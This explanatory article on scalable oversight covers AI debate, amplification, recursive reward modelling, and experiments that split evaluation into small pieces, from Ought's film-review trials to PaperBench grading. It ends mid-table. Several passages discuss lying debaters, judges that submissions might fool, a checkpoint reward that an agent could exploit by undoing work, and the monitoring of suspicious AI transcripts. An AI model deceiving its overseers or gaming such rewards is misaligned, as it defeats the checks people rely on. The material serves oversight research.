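A judge can also assess a whole question from one line of argument when nobody has laid the arguments out as a tree. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of argument instead of listing every argument about beaches, weather and cost. The judge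 treats its outcome as evidence about the others, much as an amateur might judge two Go players by watching them play one game.

### The PSPACE result

To estimate how much a limited judge could decide in this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. This means the number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³, and so more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

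If H works alone, it can decide only problems that are easy enough for it to solve. If an AI system supplies an answer x for H to check, H can also decide problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, the class known as NP. With two debaters, Alice wins if she can find a statement x for which H accepts her side whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

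∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, and the x's are the statements that the debaters make in turn. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

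A dispute over how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20) can be settled with 20 exchanges and one test, instead of more than a million tests. Suppose Alice gives a total. She must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

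Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect any practical system to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, whereas real ones will miss arguments. It also assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and can be a different algorithm for each problem. A human judge may prefer a familiar falsehood or fail to follow a debate about concepts that are new to her. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Any evidence they reveal must be genuine, and they can't usefully debate a question such as how a coin landed unless someone shows the coin.

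The halving trick also works for checking a long simulation, provided that each step has only one correct result. If the steps involve random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose noise that looks plausible at every step but adds up to an extremely improbable outcome, and Bob can't show that any single step is wrong.

In theory, the three procedures can solve problems of similar difficulty. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* placed debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification with a restricted form of HCH at PSPACE or above. A follow-up by the same author, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised the lower bound for amplification to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. These results assume ideal training, so they are a poor guide to choosing a method for an actual network.

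The 2018 debate paper reports one experiment, in which the judge was also a program and had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, and the lying one had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest one for 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. When the lying program could change its digit, the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. This suggests that opponents can pick useful evidence for a weak judge, but the experiment involved no language and no tree of subclaims.

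### What a verdict costs, and what it has to trust

Splitting a question into ten parts, and each part into ten more, for four levels produces 10,000 leaves. At five minutes each, judging them all takes about 833 hours. Somebody also has to combine the answers for the 1,111 questions above the leaves, which adds another 93 hours at the same rate.

The other procedures save time by having a person look at less. The table uses a generous estimate of five minutes to read one of a model's answers or follow one exchange in a debate.

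| Procedure | A person's work for one verdict | Time | What the person has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge every leaf | 10,000 leaves, then 1,111 combinations | 926 hours | The split and the people |
| Iterated amplification, after training | Ten answers from the model | 50 minutes | What the model has learned about everything below the top level |
| Recursive reward modelling | Ten reports from assistants | 50 minutes | The assistants, and the completeness of their checks |
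| Debate | Four exchanges and one leaf | 25 minutes | The opponent's ability and motive to find the worst flaw |

The table leaves out training. If a person had needed five minutes for each example of splitting in the 2018 experiments, the 6,000 to 24,000 examples per task would have taken 500 to 2,000 hours, and those tasks were puzzles. Amplification therefore makes little sense for a single review, but it could be worthwhile for somebody who needs thousands of verdicts of the same kind. Recursive reward modelling is similar in this respect.

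With amplification, each of the ten answers the person reads stands in for 1,000 leaves that nobody has examined for this verdict. If the model has learned something wrong about one kind of leaf, the person sees only a confident answer at the top.

Debate needs a person to judge only one leaf, and the verdict on that leaf is evidence about the other 9,999 only because of how the debaters chose it. If one leaf is bad and Bob picks the right branch nine times out of ten at each of the four levels, he will reach the bad leaf only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Some arguments also have flaws that neither side can feasibly find, which later debate protocols are designed to address.

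In return, debate eases the problem of the incomplete list. In amplification, the flaw stays hidden unless somebody asks about the booking server, the records server and the router together. In debate, Bob only has to name that route after Alice has called the network secure, even if nobody had thought of it when the debate began. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage of debate when good subquestions are too hard for a person to think of. They add that amplification could share it if the system that asks the questions were trained to expose contradictions in the answers. Both methods still depend on how good the searcher is, and the failed attacks on Zero Energy show that a capable searcher's failure to find a flaw can be weak evidence that there is none.

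*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read in principle. In its main method, Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step against its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, nearly all of them just to find the step.

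They give around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". That is a little optimistic, because their formula depends on the length of the computation. For a billion billion steps, it gives about 63 bits, which is still very few. But they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list tests with actual language models as future work.

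Less is known about how the procedures compare in practice. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and the supervision of reasoning steps for AI agents in real use. Researchers have also begun testing debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker judge produce better reward labels for a stronger model's answers than judging the answers alone.

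### Rules for combining the answers

Whoever runs one of these procedures has to choose a recombination rule that fits the question, because none of the procedures has a single fixed rule. Four kinds of rule are common.

Logical conjunction is the strictest rule, under which the root is true exactly when every part is true. Applying it takes no judgement, though for a network it still requires a complete list of routes. Debate suits questions of this form because Bob has to find only one false part.

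The weakest-link rule resembles conjunction but applies to arguments. It rejects an argument if any step is bad, and if evaluators give grades instead of ticks, the whole argument gets the grade of its worst step. Ought (2020) built arguments that suit this rule. An expert supported a claim about a film review with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. A rejected argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a clerk reaches the invoice total by adding 5,800 for 300 × 19 to 1,496 for 84 × 19. Both figures are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the rule correctly rejects the clerk's working even though the total of 7,296 is right.

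Weighted scores let strong parts make up for weak ones. Suppose evaluators rate two transit designs out of ten, where higher is always better. Design A gets 8 for usefulness, 4 for cost and 6 for risk. Design B gets 5, 8 and 7. If usefulness counts for half the total, cost for 30 per cent and risk for 20 per cent, A wins by 6.4 to 6.3. If usefulness and cost each count for 40 per cent instead, B wins by 6.6 to 6.0, even though the ratings are the same. Trading one quality against another is reasonable for a transit system but can be disastrous for a network. If the booking server scores zero and the practice's other 19 devices score ten, the average is 9.5 even though customers can read one another's records.

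Debate is harder to apply to scores, because no single leaf decides the result. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater should summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts are simply added together, as in the invoice, but the researchers aren't sure that it works in general. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if somebody has overstated it.

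The last option is for a person to read the answers and decide on an overall verdict without a formula. Christiano and colleagues plan to combine the answers about transit designs this way, and recursive reward modelling also leaves the overall evaluation to the user. A person can notice that two acceptable parts don't fit together, which an average would not reveal. But she may also be swayed by the best-written report, and two people with the same reports may disagree. In iterated amplification, a second model learns to imitate how she weighs the answers and then combines answers on her behalf, so her priorities affect many cases she never sees. If she gives more weight to short waits than to construction costs, the model is likely to do the same for cities she has never looked at.

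## What happened when each person saw only one piece?

Ought tested the weakest-link rule with people in an experiment published in January 2020. It wanted to know whether evaluators who each see one step of an argument can together tell a true claim from a false one. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. One person can easily read a whole review, so someone who had read it could give the correct verdict.

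### One step of an argument about a film

In each trial, an Ought employee acting as the expert read a randomly chosen review and wrote a root claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert who had also read the review supplied opposing quotations, but could only quote and not explain what the quotations were meant to show.

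Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, evaluators saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims were placed between the root claim and the quotations, and different people judged different steps of the argument. Some evaluators saw the root claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. Each evaluator had at most about 600 characters of argument to read, while a review might run to 5,000.

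The experts wrote arguments about 51 reviews. The main analysis covers the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. At depth 2, these arguments had 207 steps in total, about four each. Across all three depths, Ought collected 2,722 judgements.

To turn the estimates into a verdict, Ought first merged the evaluators' estimates for each step by taking a chosen percentile. If four evaluators say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent and the 1st is barely above 10, so using the 1st in effect lets the most sceptical evaluator decide. A step passed if its merged estimate exceeded a chosen threshold, and the weakest-link rule then determined the verdict from the step results.

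### How well the combined verdicts did

Evaluators who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 out of 51 right. This was reassuring because it meant people couldn't guess the answers from the claims alone.

For the other versions, Ought wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims, so it looked for settings that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80 per cent and chose those with the highest recall (the share of true claims that the method accepts). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The table gives the depth-2 results, first for the fitted settings and then for three others that Ought reported. The numbers of claims in the last three rows are calculated from the published rates.

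| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% (fitted) | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The method reached a precision of 0.91 without any evaluator reading the review, but Ought chose the settings that produced this figure after seeing the data. The same search made even the depth-0 evaluators, who had no evidence, look good. With the best settings they reached a precision of 1.0, because the method accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

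The third row is probably a fairer guide to the results a supervisor would get. A supervisor choosing the settings in advance could easily pick the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, which roughly means failing a step when a quarter of the evaluators think it more likely wrong than right. With those settings, two in five accepted claims were false. Overall accuracy was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim unread.

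The precision figures also depend on the even mix of true and false claims. If only one claim in ten were true and the fitted settings caught errors at the same rate, just over half of the accepted claims would be true.

These numbers give even weaker evidence that splitting helped. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so its evaluator sees the whole argument. With its own fitted settings, depth 1 reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65 on all 51 arguments. It accepted nine true claims and two false ones, while depth 2 accepted ten true claims and one false one. Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly, and some depth-2 evaluators had slightly more text to work with. No group saw a whole depth-2 argument at once, so the experiment also can't show how much the evaluators lost by seeing only one step each.

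One problem was that evaluators of the same step disagreed widely. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging would therefore have accepted more false claims, which helps to explain why the method worked best when the most sceptical evaluator had something close to a veto. A typical depth-2 argument collected about 32 judgements across its steps, and one very low estimate was enough to get it rejected. As a result, the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

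Still, the evaluators did find some of the bad steps. Going by the 25th percentile, nine of the arguments for false claims had a step that scored below 25 per cent, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. The arguments for the other 16 false claims had no step that scored that low.

### The evidence that wasn't there

Ought examined each mistake made using the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold, and counted nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. (Its published rates imply eight false acceptances. One argument exactly on the threshold might explain the difference.) Evaluators had overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight of the nine. These counts overlap because an argument could go wrong for more than one reason.

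One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". An evaluator who sees only these quotations has decent grounds for accepting the claim, because the reviewer calls the people in the film activists, kids and brats, and says they are angry at their parents.

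But Ebert meant adults in their twenties who behave childishly. Anyone who read the review could work this out, partly because one of the group is a college graduate. The second expert knew it too, but could reply only with a quotation of up to 200 characters, and the clues to the group's ages were hard to fit into one. As Ought describes the general pattern, the claim looks more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10 per cent likely given the full review as well.

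An alert evaluator might have noticed that neither quotation mentions a school. The evaluator's job would have been easier if the second expert could have written "they are too old for school" and supported that with its own evidence. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals but had not yet tested them.

Another example is more worrying because the gap was plainly visible. The root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political points about Chinese history and its criticism of Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of the subclaims identified the political statement as what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was in fact the film's artistic treatment of history.

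At the veterinary practice, the evaluators missed the flaw because none of them received the question that joined the three devices. Here the evaluators of the root step received the joining question, with all four subclaims on the same screen, and still missed the leap. The second expert couldn't help, because no passage in the review states what an argument about it has left out. So writing a leaf for every combination isn't enough if the person who gets the leaf checks only whether the pieces sound related.

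The false rejections had more varied causes. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. One review describes at length how a decent woman named Ruth puts up with rude and hostile people until she snaps. The whole paragraph shows that the reviewer approves, but no single sentence does, so there is nothing short to quote. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve.

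The answer key was also sometimes doubtful. Ought judged that the root claim wasn't necessarily false in three of the nine false acceptances, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the twelve false rejections. The evaluators may therefore have been less wrong than the totals suggest. But these were supposed to be claims on which a reader of the whole text could be 90 per cent sure, so doubtful answers may be a bigger problem on harder material.

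In other respects the experiment was probably an easy test. The experts knew its purpose and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 arguments, and the claims stayed close to what the reviews said. Many evaluators judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and discarded judgements when people said they already knew too much.

### Ten minutes per programmer

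Ought had tried a rougher experiment in the autumn of 2018, when it was still splitting the work itself. Programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers expected the problems in the experiment to take a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

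In the relay, each player had ten minutes. The first received the problem, made notes in a shared document and began writing code. The second, who had seen none of this, took over the notes and the code, and so on. The relay ended when somebody got the right answer, which the website confirms automatically.

A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and solved four.

The score is low, but the players spent only 48 hours on all 40 problems. If every turn lasted the full ten minutes, that is 288 turns, or about 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range the organisers expected for one person working alone. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, so many of the failed attempts simply ran out of players. Others came very close. Thirteen attempts at a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer off by a hundred-millionth, which counts as unsolved.

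More players didn't always help. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program wrongly set the marker for a number's first digit to "False", and the error was still there when the last player finished. The organisers thought it had probably contributed to the failure. In a program of that size, the bad line was hard to find in ten minutes.

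One player compared the relay to returning to their own project after a break without having left proper notes. Sometimes the player could grasp the problem quickly and carry on. At other times, earlier players had left ten pages of notes listing everything they had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes.

The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear job to do. On one problem about prime numbers, according to the notes, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code.

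Players also developed some remedies. They used square brackets and crossed-out text to show later players which notes they could skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out the next steps, which left less time for the puzzle but may have been worthwhile.

The organisers said that relay with inexperienced players was "probably less efficient" at Project Euler problems than working alone, but noted that they had not compared the two rigorously. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems, and practised teams might have learned to split the work better. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later added that the puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results.

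Another reason not to read too much into the relay is that its players could see everything their predecessors had written but lacked the time to take it in. An evaluator who gets a well-prepared leaf, by contrast, has plenty of time for a small question but can't see anything else. Ought's 2019 experiments used software called Mosaic, which showed each person only one node of a tree.

### Articles written by people who never saw the outline

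A crowd-work project at Carnegie Mellon University had a better result. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) explores whether a computer system can assemble a coherent overview of a topic from the work of contributors who each see only part of it. Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur built a prototype and hired non-experts through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

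*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes how each worker gathered information on a small segment of the topic. A machine-learning program sorted their findings, used them to hand out new assignments, and gradually developed a structure for the final article. Nobody wrote an outline at the start. Kittur reasoned that a supervisor who sets the outline in advance often has to do so without knowing much about the subject.

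The team tried the system on 11 questions, including how to unclog a bathroom drain, what to do about a PlayStation 3 with a solid yellow light, and which day trips from Barcelona are best. Paid reviewers rated the resulting articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. Travel was an exception, perhaps because commercial travel sites are already good. An article cost about $100 to produce.

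Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) adds that the reviewers also came from Mechanical Turk. Their ratings are decent evidence that ordinary people found the articles useful and readable, but weaker evidence that the advice was correct, since a lay reader may be no better than the writers at spotting a bad repair tip.

The system groups short passages of text by topic, using a component called Alloy. In *Alloy*, Chang, Kittur and Hahn describe what went wrong when earlier systems gave each worker a small, fixed batch. Workers invented very narrow categories when the items in their batch were too similar, and very broad ones when the items were too different. One earlier system sorted colours into overlapping categories that included "green", "seafoam green", "blue", "aqua" and "pastels". Categories could overlap like this even if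 every worker judged their own batch sensibly. In another earlier system, showing workers more items led to significantly better categories.

Alloy lets workers look beyond their batch. A worker starts with four random passages. If any seem too similar, she replaces them with others from the full collection until all four belong to different topics. She highlights one to three keywords in each passage. The program uses these to search the whole collection, and she marks each of the top nine results as similar or different. She can change her keywords and search again if the results are poor.

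Software then combines the work of many people. It learns which keywords distinguish one topic from another, so a careless choice does limited damage. On a question about a blocked drain, one worker highlighted "use", "a" and "plunger". Only "plunger" helps much, and the software can give less weight to a word that different workers pair with very different labels. Other workers then merge groups that mean the same thing, such as "sunlight" and "natural lighting", and sort the passages that the software can't classify confidently.

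*Mechanical Novel* (2016) applies a similar approach to fiction. Crowd workers choose goals for the whole work and evaluate lower-level pieces against those goals, which helps keep the result consistent.

### Why the articles held together

The most useful difference is probably that Alloy's workers could get context when they needed it. Each had a small job but could search the whole collection, while Ought's evaluators had only the quotations somebody had picked for them. In the high-school example, an evaluator who could have searched the review for words like "college" or "school" might have changed her mind within a minute. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues similarly hoped that people could deal with a hundred-page document by looking up small parts of it. On this point, the Knowledge Accelerator is closer to their proposal than the film-review experiment is.

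The articles also had a program to keep track of the whole. In the relay, the players had to keep track themselves by writing notes, and each new player had to spend part of a short turn reading them.

But the articles had an easier standard to meet. An article about drains can contain one poor tip and still be better than most web pages, whereas one wrong line may make a program give the wrong answer, as the 41 players found, and one unsupported word can make a root claim false. The question about the veterinary practice's network is much more like the program. The Knowledge Accelerator is therefore encouraging evidence that strangers can assemble something coherent from fragments, but it provides little evidence about whether they can certify that the result has no errors.

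These explanations are guesses, because the studies differ in many ways at once. For example, nobody ran the film-review experiment with a search box, which would have been an easy way to find out how much the missing context mattered. The failures also do not show that the tasks were impossible to split, since a better split or better-trained evaluators might have succeeded.

None of the studies used a large tree either. Ought's depth-2 arguments averaged about four steps, the relay was a chain, and the Knowledge Accelerator collected and merged contributions in stages instead of passing verdicts up through many levels. The finance office's expense report has 900 leaves, far more than anything Ought tested. Ought expected larger trees to help because they leave room for context that a few short quotations can't convey, and it hoped eventually to check claims about entire collections of books.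 Under the weakest-link rule, though, every extra step also gives an evaluator another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Ought's arguments were too short to show which effect would be stronger.

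## Does splitting help people and models to check AI output?

Researchers could build much larger trees than Ought's if language models did most of the small tasks and people judged only a sample.

### Summaries of summaries

In the first large test of splitting, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so the task had to be split for the model as well as for the people supervising it.

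A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, using summaries of earlier passages for context. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This process repeated until one summary of the whole book remained, usually after three rounds of combining.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries or by comparing two of the model's summaries and picking the better one. To judge a summary of a passage, they read the passage, but to judge a higher-level summary, they read only the summaries below it and treated those as the original text. If a lower summary misstated whom the heroine married, a higher one that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people check the book, but decided against it because GPT-3 could process only a limited amount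 of text at once and because it would have added complexity.

To judge the final summaries, they did need people who had read the books. They took 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training, and had two people read each one and rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a six and more than 15 per cent got a five. Readers gave the same scores to some summaries written by people. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

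They also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual tasks in the tree. The researchers attributed this to errors that accumulated from level to level. Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other problems were omissions, such as a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. The researchers also worried that summaries could miss themes that build up slowly, such as a growing resentment, because each sign may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

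A side experiment suggests that summaries lose less of what matters when every step includes a question to answer. The team ran the tree again on stories from a reading test, attaching a question about the story to each step. In a sample of 100, the resulting summaries correctly answered 29 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The sample was small and the researchers did the marking, but it makes sense that knowing what a summary is for helps whoever writes it.

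### A research paper in hundreds of criteria

Splitting up the grading of a piece of research takes more care than cutting a novel into passages, which a program can do without understanding the text. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by reading each paper and writing code from scratch that should reproduce its results. An expert may need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the OpenAI team split up the grading.

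Each paper has its own rubric, a tree of requirements. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 each. Counting branches as well as leaves, the smallest rubric has 94 nodes and the largest has 2,551. The team kept splitting until they thought an expert who knew the paper could judge each leaf in less than 15 minutes. Some leaves are about whether the code looks correct, others about whether it ran, and others about whether the output matches a result in the paper.

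Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. The grading relies on the rubric being complete, since a parent item counts as satisfied when all its children are. It is plausible that a rubric is complete when someone who did the research helps to write it, but nobody can fill that role for research that hasn't been done yet.

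A leaf passes or fails, and a parent's score is the average of its children's scores, weighted by how important people judged each child to be. This rule gives credit for partial progress, which can be generous. Suppose a rubric gives half the weight to a paper's main experiment and half to two minor ones. The main experiment has three equal leaves, for writing the code, running it and getting the published result. An attempt that passes every leaf except getting that result scores 83 per cent, even though it failed to reproduce the main finding.

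A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the leaves about code, without running anything. For OpenAI's model o1, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48, which the researchers call weak. How good the code looks to a judge is therefore a fairly poor guide to whether the replication works.

To save experts' time, a model grades each leaf. It receives the paper, the full rubric, that leaf and the ten files that seem most relevant, so it has far more context than Ought's evaluators had. The team tested it on attempts at five papers that people had graded leaf by leaf. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

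Accuracy was also 0.83, so the judge disagreed with the human grader on about one leaf in six, or roughly 70 leaves of an average rubric. Mistakes in both directions may largely cancel out in a weighted average, but not if the judge keeps making the same mistake. The judge models date from early 2025. The team expected later models to do better, and wanted the judges tested on submissions designed to fool them.

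These figures measure agreement on leaves, not whether an expert who examined two complete replications would rank them in the same order as their scores.

### Partial credit as a reward

Partial credit can be more useful in training than in a final verdict. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task learns nothing from an attempt that nearly succeeds.

In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One explores a simulated environment, invents a task, carries it out and saves a snapshot of the environment after each subtask. The other then attempts the task, and a program compares the resulting states with the snapshots. The second model gets a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it fails, its reward is the fraction of snapshots it matched, such as 0.75 for three out of four.

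The training method runs several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing. If the model completes a task 5 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts will all fail about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). With checkpoints, the model can still learn from those failures as long as some attempts got further than others.

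On AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps, the resulting agent completed 59.67 per cent of tasks. The strongest comparable method without human-written training tasks completed about 52 per cent. Training on human-written tasks reached 62.65 per cent. These figures compare whole systems, of which the checkpoints are only one part.

However, the formula counts a checkpoint if the agent reached it at any point, even if the agent later undid the work. An agent that reaches all four checkpoints and then reverses one has failed the task, but it gets the same reward as one that succeeded. The combined reward is wrong even though the program checked every part correctly.

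### Rubric scores and overall judgements

Experts can also judge two pieces of work by saying which is better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares this with rubric scoring and reports that the comparisons took experts roughly 40 per cent as long. Experts may have saved some of this time by taking mental shortcuts, but the results can't distinguish this from the more favourable possibility that comparisons capture overall quality better.

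*JudgmentBench* still warns against favoring comparisons uncritically. Someone who disputes a rubric score can see which criterion produced it, but preferences alone don't show what the experts considered. One suggested compromise is to let experts read the rubric before they compare, without using it to calculate a score.

A shared rubric doesn't guarantee that experts are judging the same thing, either. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts scored business ideas on six criteria, including technical validity and market size, with a written description for each score. They still applied different assumptions and thresholds. For example, two investors using the same description of market size may disagree about whether a market is large.

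The criteria can also overlap in practice. *SurveyLens* (2026) had experts compare automatically written literature reviews separately on content, outline and references. Experts preferred the same review for content and outline in 69.4 per cent of cases, and for content and references in 55.6 per cent, only a little more than chance. The paper's explanation is that experts partly judged the content by section titles and headings.

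It could also be that well-organised reviews really have better content, and the agreement figures alone can't rule that out. Either way, adding the content and outline scores together counts good organisation twice to some extent. An evaluator who saw the text without its headings would avoid this, but would know less about how the review fits together.

### True claims in a misleading text

Claim-by-claim fact checking, for which FActScore set out a widely used method in 2023, starts by splitting the text into short claims, usually with a model. A person or another model then checks each claim against a trusted source, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports.

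Checking claims separately can keep a reader from accepting a false statement because it fits one they have just accepted. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes Chain-of-Verification, a method intended to prevent this problem in models. A model drafts an answer, writes a checking question for each important fact in it, and answers each question independently, so that mistakes in the draft have less influence.

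But the score covers only what the text contains. Suppose a model writes this for the veterinary practice:

> Norvelin is a vaccine against cat flu. Its maker tested it on 400 cats in 2023. None of the cats had a serious reaction in the first week. By the end of 2024, 30 practices were using it.

A checker might extract five claims:

- Norvelin is a vaccine against cat flu.
- Its maker tested it on 400 cats.
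- The test took place in 2023.
- None of the cats had a serious reaction in the first week.
- By the end of 2024, 30 practices were using it.

If all five are true, the text scores 100 per cent, even though it leaves out that 60 of the cats developed kidney disease in the second month and that the maker withdrew the vaccine in 2025. A second text adds both facts but wrongly says that 40 practices used the vaccine. It scores six out of seven, or 86 per cent, but is far more useful to a vet.

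None of the five claims is false, so checking them more carefully wouldn't help. Somebody has to list what a vet needs to know and check whether the text contains it. The research-paper rubrics work like this. Their leaves come from the original paper, so an agent that omits an experiment fails the leaves for that experiment. But like a list of attacks on a network, the vet's list can be incomplete, because a reviewer who hasn't heard about the kidney disease won't include it.

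The score also depends on how finely somebody splits the text. If the sentence "Its maker tested it on 400 cats in 2023" has the wrong year, it counts as one false claim out of one when left whole, but one out of two when split. Finer splitting therefore makes the text look more accurate, though it also helps to locate the mistake. Splitting can also create errors, as it did with the dance in *Pride and Prejudice*. If somebody shortens the third sentence to "None of the cats had a serious reaction", leaving out "in the first week", a true claim becomes false.

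### Dividing the subtasks between people and a model

If people and models make different mistakes, it might help to give each the pieces that suit them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. The questions covered obscure facts, long stories, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. For three of the sources, the question was whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

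OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 paid participants without specialist knowledge, at least three for each question. They then dropped a set of easy factual questions, which left 952 for the final test. The model got 68.9 per cent of these right, and the participants' majority answer was right for 49.9 per cent.

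The researchers first tried handing whole questions to people when the model's confidence was low. The best rule reached 69.3 per cent accuracy, which is about four more correct answers out of 952. They estimated that they had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result neither establishes nor rules out a benefit.

Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78 per cent accuracy, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the transcripts it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

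Xu and colleagues tried splitting on 191 questions that the model was especially unsure about. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them all and gave its confidence in each answer. Participants had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and could override its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

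The table covers the 122 of these questions that the researchers kept for testing, and uses the majority answer where several people responded. The numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of question | Questions | Right: people alone | Right: model alone | Right: subtasks divided between them |
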